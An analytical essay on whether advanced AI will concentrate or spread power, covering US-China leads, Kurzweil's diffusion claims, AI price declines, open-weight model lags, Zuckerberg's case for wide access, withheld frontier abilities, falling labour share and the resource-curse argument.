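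Even if Fearon is right, deterrence protects a country from attack but doesn't stop a rival from growing faster. Suppose two economies start out equal, but AI and robots let one grow by 30 per cent a year while the other grows by 3 per cent. After ten years the first is about ten times the size of the second. It could outspend its rival on every kind of weapon, buy up scarce materials and offer other countries better terms for an alliance. A government is unlikely to threaten nuclear war over a rival's growth rate unless it becomes frightened enough. Rendall and colleagues note that scholars since Thucydides have considered uneven growth a cause of war.

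Forethought expects rapid AI research to lead to explosive industrial growth. Fearon is more doubtful about the speed, since even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. If he is right, the balance of power would shift over years, giving the slower country more time to copy the faster one.

The country that invents the technology may not grow fastest. Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race* (2022) reports an argument by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding that national power depends less on being first with a major technology than on applying it broadly. China's "AI Plus" plan rests on roughly the same idea. Ding's evidence comes from technologies that took decades to spread, so his argument applies best if AI progress is gradual. If AI improved very rapidly, the inventor might be far ahead before anyone else had time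 to apply it widely.

### The leads in December 2026

Estimates of China's lag range from a few months, in Minval Politika's summary, to Amodei's six to twelve months. Amodei runs one of the American companies and wants export controls on chips, so he has a stake in how people see that lag. He estimates that the leading American companies are only a few months apart. No public estimate is close to the three-year lead in Kokotajlo's argument.

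Forethought's growth estimates give a rough idea of how large a lead those lags represent. In 2025 it estimated that the effective computing behind the best models, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, was growing more than tenfold a year, or more than 30-fold including improvements made after the main stage of training.

| Lag | Gap at tenfold yearly growth | Gap at 30-fold yearly growth |
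|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 2.3-fold |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 5.5-fold |
| 12 months | 10-fold | 30-fold |

If progress has since doubled in speed, as METR found at Anthropic, and the lags have stayed the same, each gap is the square of the one in the table, so a 12-month lag would mean at least a 100-fold gap in effective computing.

Users notice much less than that. In the March ranking that Heffernan cites, the best American model was 39 points ahead of the best Chinese one. If those points work like chess ratings, people would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. Many everyday requests are easy enough for either model, so the ranking probably understates the difference on hard research. It also omits unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both held back finished models, and a rival might be hiding one too.

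A follower could also close the lag and still be behind in computing. If a Chinese company stole the best American model tomorrow, it would match the Americans in model quality but have fewer chips to run the model on. By Heffernan's figures, the five big American companies will spend more than seven times as much in 2026 as their four Chinese counterparts. If spending is a fair guide to computing, the Americans could run more than seven times as many copies. In a runaway, those copies would do the research, so the Americans could pull ahead again unless the extra copies mostly duplicated each other's work.

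## How fast AI reaches households

Rival developers can catch up by spending money on chips and researchers, but households have to wait until somebody sells the technology at a price they can afford. Ray Kurzweil thinks this wait is short and getting shorter.

### Kurzweil's argument

The argument starts from the falling price of computing. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) calculated that the computing power a dollar buys doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he extended the yearly doubling to information technology in general and predicted that everything important would eventually be information technology.

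He thinks this protects ordinary people because the rich pay a lot for early versions that work badly, and by the time the technology works well it costs almost nothing. In 2005 he put the lag between early and late adopters at about ten years and expected it to shrink to a couple of years over the next two decades. That fits his estimate that the pace of technical change doubles every decade, since halving ten years twice gives two and a half years.

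The ten-year figure also fits his price trend. If the first buyers can pay R times as much as a household, and the price falls by a factor of f each year, then

household's wait in years = log R / log f

With R at 1,000 and prices halving every year, the wait is ten years. For the wait to be two years, prices would have to fall about 32-fold a year.

Joseph Ting, a public health academic in Queensland, wrote to Kurzweil in 2014 about technologies that might enhance the body and mind. He feared that people who could afford them would outdo and outlive those who could not. In their exchange, *Potential for the elite to dominate the singularity*, Kurzweil replied that information technology gets about 50 per cent cheaper every year. He wrote that only the wealthy could afford mobile phones 15 years earlier, and that there were now about six billion. He also said 3D printing would make physical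 devices almost free too.

Ting accepted that phones had spread but denied that this narrowed the difference in quality. He compared the latest iPhone with a Nokia that could not reach the internet, and pointed out that mobile networks in poor countries were often slow whatever phone a person had. He expected the best and worst enhancements to both improve, but with a wide gap still between them.

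Ting and Kurzweil were partly talking about different things, since a short lag can coexist with a large gap when the technology improves quickly. But Ting's example also weakens Kurzweil's claim about lag. Someone in 2014 whose phone could only make calls and send texts had roughly what a rich buyer had in 1999, and so was about 15 years behind. Kurzweil's six billion also overstates how many people had phones, because many had more than one subscription. The mobile industry's own association counted about 3.6 billion individual subscribers in 2014, or half the world's population.

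### How earlier technologies spread

The share of people who own a new technology usually follows an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly while the product is expensive and unfamiliar, quickly once ordinary buyers can afford it, and slowly again as it reaches people who are poor, remote or uninterested. A common formula is

share at time t = S / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where S is the share that will eventually adopt it, m is the date when half of them have done so, and r sets the speed. Going from 10 to 90 per cent of the final share takes about 4.4/r years.

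The curve has no natural beginning, because the share only gets closer and closer to zero as one goes back in time. Anyone who measures the lag from "the invention" therefore has to pick an event. In a 2006 talk, Kurzweil said the telephone took half a century to reach a quarter of the American population and the Web took seven years. The approximate American figures below, some for homes and some for people, show how much the starting date matters:

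| Technology | A quarter had it | Years from an early start | Years from a later start | Further years to reach about nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1917 | 86, from Faraday's generator | 35, from Edison's New York power station | 31 |
| Computer | 1994 | 49, from the ENIAC computer | 19, from the first popular home kit | 22 |
| Mobile phone | 1998 | 52, from the first car-phone service | 15, from the first American cellular network | 15 |
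| Internet | 1998 | 29, from the ARPANET network | 7, from the Web's public release | 23 |

Kurzweil's figure of seven years for the Web's adoption is right counting from 1991, but the lag is four times as long counting from ARPANET, the research network that grew into the internet. The lag also depends on whether we count homes with a telephone or telephones per person. More than a third of American homes had a telephone by 1920, but there was not one telephone for every four Americans until the late 1940s.

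The last column is less favourable to Kurzweil. With the later starting dates, the time to reach the first quarter of Americans fell from 35 years for electricity to seven for the internet, but the time from one quarter to nine tenths fell only from 31 years to 23. Adoption sped up much less for late adopters, the people the diffusion claim is meant to reassure.

Adoption can also go backwards. About 41 per cent of American homes had a telephone in 1930 but only 31 per cent in 1933, because families cancelled their service during the Depression. In the early 1930s nearly nine in ten American city homes had electricity, but only about one farm in ten did. Falling prices were not enough to bring electricity to most farms, because private companies saw little profit in running wires to them. Most farms got it only after the federal government began lending money for rural lines.

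In poorer countries, some technologies have spread much faster than others. More than 140 years after Edison's power station opened, over 600 million people have no electricity, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa. That region never had more than about two landlines per 100 people, yet mobile subscriptions there rose from about two per 100 people in 2000 to more than 80 two decades later. A mobile network needs no wire to each home, and people could buy calls in small amounts. Internet access spread less evenly. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimated that 93 per cent of people in high-income countries were online in 2024, compared with 27 per cent in low-income ones.

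The mobile phone, Kurzweil's favourite example, is therefore the most favourable case. AI has a further advantage, because anyone with a phone and a connection can start using it the same day. But most people in the poorest countries cannot use it until they get a connection.

### The price of old capability

AI has been getting cheaper much faster than Kurzweil's rule would predict. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises a study by the research group Epoch AI, which tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five standard AI tests over the past three years. The tests covered mathematics, science and games such as chess. On average, the cost fell 47 per cent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year.

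The price falls fastest just after AI first reaches a score, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition brings the price down. The table shows how the price of a task that costs $1,000 today would fall. Its last column assumes that the rate of decline slows steadily over the first two years and then stays at 4.7-fold a year.

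| Years from now | Halving every year | 13-fold every year | 75-fold at first, then slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 | $77 | $27 |
| 2 | $250 | $6 | $3 |
| 3 | $125 | 46 cents | 61 cents |

If the price of AI falls 13-fold a year, a household with a thousandth of the first buyers' budget would wait about 2.7 years to afford what they bought. That is close to the wait of a couple of years that Kurzweil predicted for about now.

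In the study's most striking example, the price of scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science fell 725-fold in less than 18 months. In January 2025 an OpenAI model could do it for about 30 cents a question, and by the end of that period another could do it for four hundredths of a cent. At the study's average rate of decline, 13-fold a year, the price would have fallen only 47-fold in that time.

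Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Earlier work by Epoch AI found declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the list price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or only threefold a year. Mozilla tracked one level of capability into its later years, when prices fall more slowly, and measured price per unit of text rather than per correct answer. Even at threefold a year, the household with a thousandth of the budget would wait about six years instead of ten.

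One reader of the Epoch summary objected that AI companies lose money, so investors may be paying for part of the fall in prices. But a steady subsidy, such as always charging half of what the service costs to provide, would lower the price every year without changing how fast it falls. Only a growing subsidy could make prices fall faster than costs, and it would have to grow enormously to explain much of a 13-fold yearly fall. If the subsidy ended, households would face a one-off price rise, and at the recent pace of decline a doubling would set them back by about three months.

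Another reader argued that the price of finished work probably falls more slowly than the price of AI that can reach a given test score. Somebody still has to check the answer, repeat failed attempts and take responsibility for the result. If a tax return needs $10 of AI and $90 of an accountant's time, making the AI free saves only 10 per cent.

#### Why the frontier stays expensive

All these estimates track the price of a fixed score, so they show how soon today's abilities become cheap, not what the best AI costs on a given day. *The Price of Progress* found that much of the improvement on benchmarks came from models that cost more to run. The newsletter Interconnects describes open-weight models as perpetually catching up, because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

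In July 2026, Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reported the average cost per task in tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis. DeepSeek's most capable model cost 4 cents, Moonshot's Kimi K3 cost 95 cents, and Anthropic's Fable, the most capable of the three, cost $2.75. If the price of Fable's abilities fell 13-fold a year, someone who could pay only 4 cents a task would have to wait about 20 months for them, and by then a different model would be the best.

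Subscriptions let Americans with ordinary incomes use some of the most capable public models at a fixed price. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, its researcher Noam Brown pointed out that $20 a month now bought a model that surpasses top human intelligence in some domains. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, which quotes him, found that most users' reactions were negative because the model often misjudged what they wanted.

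That is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's picture of a technology that only the rich can afford at first. A customer in a rich country often waits only days for the best public model. Rich and ordinary users differ mostly in how much they can use it, since a $20 monthly subscription buys a limited amount of work and a company can pay for thousands of copies. In a country the World Bank classes as low-income, a year of that subscription would cost at least a fifth of the average person's yearly income.

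### From the frontier to a home computer

The owner of a rented model can raise the price or withdraw it. A household that wants AI nobody can take away needs an open-weight model and a computer that can run it. According to the blog solresol, an AI ability usually appears first in specialist systems, then in frontier models, open-weight models, cheap or free models, models that run on a good graphics card, and finally models that run on an ordinary office computer.

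The best open-weight model follows closed models after a short lag. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long before each open-weight model a public closed model had first scored as well, using an index designed to stay comparable over time. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

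The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, so measuring it on release day understates the usual lag. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer.

Most other estimates from 2026 are slightly higher. Epoch AI found that the lag has averaged four months since January, and Mozilla's own calculation gave 4.4 months. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the British government's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

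The choice of test explains some of the differences between estimates of the lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably a better guide to performance on new work. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz guessed that Kimi K3 was about six months behind, a smaller gap than for earlier Chinese models, but added that "the months are denser now" because frontier models are improving faster.

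#### What a household can run

Few people could run Kimi K3 at home even though its weights are free. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, the model takes up about 1.56 terabytes. Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 5090, has 32 gigabytes of memory, so a household would need 49 of them just to hold the model, which would cost more than $120,000 at $2,500 each.

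Smaller models are less capable but can run on cheaper machines. In a 2025 analysis, which Longterm Wiki preserves, Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the lag in real use might be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests. Epoch AI also wrote that models able to run on a personal computer are accessible to billions of people. That estimate is too high if the computer needs this card, which costs more than twice the average yearly income in a low-income country.

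Mozilla's figures from September 2026 suggest the gap is still considerable. On an index where the leading models score in the low sixties, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single processor scored 23 points below. Tom's Hardware says this gap is larger than the four-month figure implies. The term "single processor" is misleading for a household, because one model in that class needs a data-centre chip with at least 180 gigabytes of memory.

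Phones are further behind. The investor Tomasz Tunguz calculated that it took 23 months for a free model that runs entirely on a phone to match GPT-4o, which was released in May 2024. He compared the two on a test of short programming problems, which covers much less than people use GPT-4o for, so the full lag is probably longer than two years.

A model two years behind the best ones can still be very useful. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis of the plant's disease from a model on the phone, without a mobile signal. The farmer only needs a model that is good enough for this task, and a better one in California doesn't make the diagnosis worse. Kurzweil's argument works best in cases like this.

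### How many people use AI

More than a billion people now use AI. Pew Research Center surveys found that 18 per cent of American adults had tried ChatGPT by the summer of 2023, 23 per cent by February 2024 and 34 per cent by mid-2025. ChatGPT therefore reached a quarter of American adults about a year and a half after its release, compared with seven years for the Web. As with the Web, adoption looks much slower if counted from an earlier date, such as the 1950s, when researchers were already building neural networks. Trying a free website once is a much smaller commitment than buying a computer or having a telephone installed.

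AI use is uneven between countries, though less so than with earlier technologies at the same age. Microsoft estimated that about 16 per cent of the world's people used generative AI in the second half of 2025, with about 25 per cent in the richer countries it calls the Global North and 14 per cent in the Global South. Use was highest in the United Arab Emirates, at an estimated 64 per cent, compared with 28 per cent in the United States, which builds the most AI. These figures count everyone who uses AI at all, so they don't distinguish between someone who asks a free chatbot for recipes and someone who has AI run a business.

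Personal agents, which act for their users instead of only answering them, began to spread in the autumn of 2026. In October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with the company's Muse agent in a month and a half, according to the broadcaster CNA. That is under 3 per cent of the two countries' combined population, and some of them may never have used it again.

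OpenAI launched its own agents, called Dots, in September for customers on its more expensive plans. The agents can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts that the user connects. Fortune reported that on 2 December the company opened them to people paying $20 a month. These customers waited less than three months longer than those on the expensive plans, far less than even Kurzweil's couple of years. But this compares only one company's subscribers, and most of the world's AI users pay nothing.

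Ten million accounts in six weeks is also weak evidence of how far agents will spread. Early in an S-shaped adoption curve, a product that will eventually reach 10 per cent of people can look much like one that will reach 90 per cent. An agent that spends money and sends messages needs more trust than a chatbot, so fewer people might end up using it.

### What could slow the spread

Prices fall only if supply keeps up with demand. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that the world's chip capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, but demand for chips still exceeded supply. Mozilla recorded a first sign of strain on 16 August, when DeepSeek raised the price of its models' output by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, the first increase in the list price of an open-weight model. If the 13-fold trend otherwise continued, a rise of that size would set users back four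 to seven months.

A runaway could cause a larger shortage. Suppose an hour on a chip brings in $3 when it serves households, but would be worth $30 to the company if it ran AI researchers. The company would have reason to move its chips to research until households paid about ten times as much. If prices otherwise kept falling at the recent rate, a tenfold rise would set households back by about 11 months, and the AI researchers might make a great deal of progress in that time. More chips would eventually relieve the shortage, but factories and power stations take years to build.

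Newer models may also need more computing for each task. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) recounts Ord's argument that models must run for longer to solve harder problems. A company pays for training once and spreads the cost over all its customers, but each request needs its own computing. If the hardest task AI can do needed 13 times as much computing each year, falling prices would only just offset the increase, and the newest abilities would never get cheaper.

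In the same account, Epoch AI replies that Ord underestimates how fast the cost of any particular task will fall. There is also some evidence that costs at the frontier are not rising out of control. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, looked at the length of tasks that AI can complete, counting only successes that cost less than a set fraction of what a human would charge. That length doubled about every three months, whether the limit was strict or loose. Redwood cautions that AI may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of any given length, which would make it look more affordable than it is.

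Open-weight models depend on companies choosing to publish them. In August 2026, seven of the ten models that developers used most on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were open-weight models built in China, according to Mozilla. Based on Raschka's figures, the lag in December would have been about six months instead of three if Chinese companies had not published their best models. In the summer of 2026, the American government considered banning open-weight models but decided against it.

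Closed companies are also getting better at stopping rivals from training on their models' answers. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November that this, together with tighter limits on renting chips, could put Chinese models nine months behind. It noted that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on an Artificial Analysis index, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Part of that gap comes from recent changes to the index's tests that hurt the Chinese models.

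#### Robots and other physical goods

Copying a trained AI model costs almost nothing, but each additional robot needs its own motors, batteries and metal. Kurzweil expected this difference to disappear. *The Singularity Is Near* predicted that in the 2020s cheap tabletop machines would make almost any product from inexpensive raw materials. As of December 2026, nobody sells such a machine, and 3D printers have not made phones or washing machines almost free.

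Lithium batteries are a better guide to how prices fall when a physical product improves quickly. According to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*, their price fell about 100-fold between 1991 and 2024. That was a great success for a manufactured product, but it averages only about 13 per cent a year. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for a household robot at $20,000. If its price fell as fast as battery prices did, it would take more than 21 years to reach $1,000. It would take a little over four years with the 50 per cent yearly fall that Kurzweil described to Ting, and 14 months at the pace of AI software.

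Advanced AI could bring robots to households sooner by designing simpler robots and running the factories that make them. If robots did most of the work of building more robots, their price might fall much faster than battery prices did. Somebody would still have to build the first factories and mines, and early robots would probably go to the companies that could earn the most from them. A household could therefore have an excellent AI doctor on its phone for years before it could afford a robot to care for a sick person.

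## Whether access to AI gives ordinary people power

Even if the best AI reached every household within months at almost no cost, ordinary people might gain little power from it. Three things could spread: use of a model, ownership of what it produces, and influence over collective decisions such as laws, taxes and wars. Kurzweil's examples of phones and computers are mostly evidence that use spreads.

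AI use can spread while ownership and influence become more concentrated. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, ten own all the businesses and the other 990 work for them. The town taxes all income at the same rate. Everybody then gets the same excellent AI assistant. Output triples, but the businesses need less labour, so the workers' share of income falls from 60 to 20 per cent.

| | Before | After |
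|---|---|---|
| People with an AI assistant | 0% | 100% |
| Total income | $100 million | $300 million |
| Average worker's income | $60,600 | $60,600 |
| Average owner's income | $4 million | $24 million |
| Workers' share of tax revenue | 60% | 20% |

The workers earn as much as before and have a useful assistant, so they may well live better. But an average owner now earns 396 times as much as a worker, up from 66, and can easily outbid the workers for land or political advertising. The town's government also loses much less of its revenue if the workers refuse to pay taxes. The fall in the workers' share is an assumption, and people disagree about whether AI would cause it.

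### Zuckerberg's case for wide access

Mark Zuckerberg argues that access to AI gives ordinary people power. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August 2026, he wrote that no single superintelligence could be good to everyone, because people's interests conflict. He concludes that safety has to come from a balance of power among many people, each with AI that serves their own goals.

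He gives two main examples. The only person with a superintelligent lawyer would win cases they deserved to lose, but courts would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one. Similarly, the only person with superhuman hacking skill could break into almost any system, but if everyone had that skill, they would find and repair the weaknesses first. On this view, wide access is a safeguard, and the most dangerous thing a company can do is train a powerful model and keep it to itself.

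Meta plans to offer free versions to billions of people and to auction extra computing to those who want more. A tenant with a free AI lawyer could therefore face a landlord who pays for 1,000 times as much computing. How much this matters depends on the kind of contest. In a model that economists often use for contests, the side with a thousandth of the resources wins with probability 1/(1 + 1000^r), where r measures how strongly extra resources affect the result:

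| r | Tenant's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 3% |
| 1 | 0.1% |

A lawsuit probably has a low r, because extra copies of a lawyer add little once one of them has found the best argument. Lobbying and share trading probably have a higher r, so Zuckerberg's lawyer is a favourable example for the claim that access to AI gives ordinary people power. Even a perfect lawyer can't do much for a tenant if landlords have lobbied successfully for laws that favour them.

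Self-improving AI also poses a problem for the essay's argument. Zuckerberg accepts that it might get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. At that ratio, an AI running on just over 1 per cent of the world's computing would produce more intelligence than all the rest. He wants companies to put enough into self-improvement to keep up, while devoting a large majority of their computing to people's own goals. But by his own figure, that majority wouldn't keep most of the intelligence working for people unless the improvements quickly reached the models they use.

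#### Meta's interest and its critics

Meta would gain if governments accepted this argument. Zuckerberg opposes rules that would delay American releases and defends training models on other models' answers, which would help a company trying to catch up. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, report that Meta has struggled to keep pace with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They quote Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, who agrees with Zuckerberg about open models but thinks only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's models.

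Roy Austin, Meta's former vice president of civil rights, doubts that the benefits of AI would reach everyone. In *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* (2026), he points out that 22 per cent of Americans have no broadband at home and about a third of the world's people are offline. The first figure overstates the barrier to access, since many Americans without home broadband have a smartphone, but being offline altogether is a serious barrier.

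Austin's more important objection is about whose interests a free agent would serve. If advertisers pay for it, they may also pay to influence what it recommends. Zuckerberg promises a private mode in which Meta can't see what users tell their agents. Axios' *Zuckerberg* notes that Meta's current policies let it train its AI on nearly every interaction, although the company recently added an incognito mode. But privacy alone wouldn't resolve Austin's objection, because an agent can favour an advertiser's product without anyone at Meta reading the conversation.

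Austin also notes that Meta is spending tens of millions of dollars against political candidates who want to regulate AI. A household with a free AI agent can't match that influence. As one limit on his own power, Zuckerberg proposes having Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria for new models and check each release against them. But he controls a majority of the shareholder votes that elect those directors.

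### The best models may stay inside

Ordinary people can use only the AI models that companies release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. The company can still use a new model in its own research after a 14-day wait, so during the pause its staff may have abilities that its customers lack.

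Companies can also release a model while holding back some of its abilities. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI would soon release its Astra model broadly but at first limit its most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers. A small business would get the same model as a large security firm, but without the abilities that could best test its own defences.

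The clearest example of withheld knowledge is from December 5th, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI*, the companies promptly told the American government and worked with officials on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings even among their own staff. Dnews' *OpenAI και Anthropic προειδοποιούν*, which prints the statement in Greek, adds that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and had always been there.

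In July, by contrast, Anthropic had published an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and a new way to attack a simplified version of the widely used AES cipher (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). Neither finding affected any system in use. The company seems to withhold such discoveries only when they could do harm.

The secrecy probably makes ordinary people safer, because publishing an attack would give it to criminals before anyone could replace the vulnerable systems. But the public has to trust two companies and a government about how serious the problem is and whether anyone is using an attack to read private messages. Even the government may not fully control the companies' research. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the National Security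 Agency asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, but they appear to have continued.

A company can also use the access it grants as a means of pressure. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho suggests that if a few suppliers controlled AI that everyone needed, they could hurt a disfavoured firm by cutting it off, or do the equivalent of calling a national strike in a foreign country. They could also make a customer's AI agents work slightly worse, which the customer would struggle to prove.

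#### What competition can do about it

Sellers lose customers when they withhold access to their models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of them leads an index of coding agents. Anthropic's customers could switch to one of these models. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it whatever its maker later decides.

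Carvalho accepts that threats to cut off access would no longer work if anyone could develop and run AGI cheaply. He thought cheap AGI had become more likely after DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025. But he expects that some power would then move to the companies that build popular services on top of the models. During the internet boom of the late 1990s, investors expected Cisco, which made network equipment, to earn enormous profits, but Google, Facebook and Amazon ended up with most of the power.

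Competition helps ordinary people less if a company gains more from using a model itself than from selling access to it. For example, a company whose model could invent profitable drugs might keep the model and sell the drugs. Outsiders could learn a lot from how long each company uses a new model before customers get it. If that delay stays at a few months while models improve, competition is probably spreading access. If it grows to a year or more, or companies permanently sell only weaker versions, even very cheap public AI would leave households far behind. Governments could require companies to publish the delay without making them reveal how their models work.

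### Income may move from workers to owners

Most people's economic power comes from selling their work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that household spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, so businesses mostly produce what people want. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people more complex ones. If AI can do the complex tasks too, wages could shrink, and production would shift towards whatever the owners of AI want.

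Zuckerberg replies that computing will always be scarce, so companies will use it to invent valuable new things instead of replacing people in existing jobs. There is something to this. If AI could do a person's job, an employer comparing the two would pay the person at most

hourly wage = value of an hour on a chip × chip hours needed to do an hour of the person's work

Suppose a chip can earn $30 an hour in drug research and would take an hour to do the bookkeeping a person does in an hour. A business would then pay a human bookkeeper up to $30 an hour. But if better software lets the chip do the same work in 36 seconds, the most the business would pay falls to 30 cents an hour. Zuckerberg's argument therefore works only if chip time gains value at least as fast as AI gets more efficient. This seems unlikely, since the price of a given AI ability has recently fallen about 13-fold a year.

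People might still prefer a human for some jobs. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives the example of teachers. Most parents would probably want a human to look after their children all day, but someone has to pay for the school. If parents lose their wages and the state gains little from educating future workers, the preference for human teachers may not create jobs for them.

#### The labour share and jobs in 2026

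American workers are getting a record low share of the economy. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) reports that pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of national income in the third quarter. This year is on track to be the first since 1929 with a share below half. The share was about 58 per cent in 1970. If it were still that high and total income were the same, workers would receive about 17 per cent more.

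A different measure, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, fell from 53.7 to 52.9 per cent between the first and second quarters, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) notes that the share has been falling for decades, as unions weakened and manufacturing jobs moved abroad. Most of the decline since 1970 therefore can't be due to modern AI. The AI boom could also lower the share without replacing any workers, by giving chipmakers very large profits.

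Drago and Laine made a more specific prediction. They expected companies to stop hiring junior office staff before they dismissed anyone, because this saves money without the cost and embarrassment of layoffs. They thought AI would then move up the organisation, and that a few companies might eventually work best with no human employees at all. The early part of this prediction has some support:

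- In the United States, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. They did not find widespread displacement.
- In France, the Banque de France found in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. It found no discernible fall in total employment there.
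- In Canada, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Fewer young people were getting jobs even in work with little exposure to AI.

The Canadian result is a reason not to blame AI for every missing junior job, since a weak market for young workers could have other causes. Productivity figures also suggest that AI's overall effect is still small. If AI had replaced a large part of the workforce, output per hour should have jumped, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that it rose only 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter, at the low end of its recent range.

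Larger effects may come later. Two Goldman Sachs analysts estimate that a 15 per cent productivity gain from AI could displace 6 to 7 per cent of jobs while AI spreads, though they also expect new jobs, according to UA.News' *Labor’s share of US output falls to record 52.8%* (2026). The pessimists would have strong evidence if output per hour rose quickly, labour's share of output fell most in the industries that used AI most, and experienced workers there began losing pay as well. Zuckerberg's view would look much more plausible if companies instead created new kinds of junior work and the employment gap for young people closed.

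#### Taxes and shared ownership

People can share in what AI produces without earning wages. In the imaginary town, a public fund that owned a quarter of the businesses would receive $60 million a year, enough to double the workers' income. Norway has done something like this with its oil. Drago and Laine put Norway's national fund at more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person.

This would be easier for some countries than others. Carvalho expects governments outside the United States to struggle to tax American AI companies, because a company can hold its intellectual property in a tax haven and charge its foreign branches for using it, so that the branches report little profit. Drago and Laine worry that any country that taxes AI heavily will fall behind its rivals. An international minimum tax could help with both problems, but governments that struggle to coordinate on slowing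 AI down may also struggle to agree on a tax.

Ownership is already very unequal. Austin notes that the richest 1 per cent of American households have as much wealth as the bottom 90 per cent. A public fund would cost much less if it bought shares before a large rise in their value than after. But whoever controls the government controls the fund, so people would keep the income from it only if they also kept their political influence.

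### Rulers who no longer need their citizens

In 1993 Vinge mentioned in passing that governments might decide they "no longer need citizens", an idea he credited to Eric Drexler, who had applied it to nanotechnology. Vinge didn't explain why a government that could do without its citizens would want to. Three works from 2025 supply much of that explanation.

Drago and Laine start from the resource curse. A state that lives on oil has less reason to build schools and protect businesses than one that lives on taxes from wages, which collects more when its citizens get richer. They fear that AI will put most governments in the oil state's position, with their revenue coming from a few AI companies. One remedy they propose is to give ordinary people AI that makes them more productive, which is the kind of AI Drago's company builds.

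Drago and Laine's own examples show how much politics matters. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The researchers Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, think rulers such as Oman's were generous because they feared revolt. Norway was a stable democracy with little corruption before it discovered its large oil reserves.

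Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would protect people from a government with advanced AI. Surveillance could reveal a rebellion before it started, and cheap drones could defeat it. They compare this to the Bronze Age, when bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could afford the best weapons, which let them dominate everyone else. Iron later made it possible to arm many ordinary soldiers, and power spread. AI might concentrate power as bronze did or spread it as iron did. An army of drones that needs an expensive data centre would favour a small elite, while cheap drones running open-weight models might help ordinary people defend themselves.

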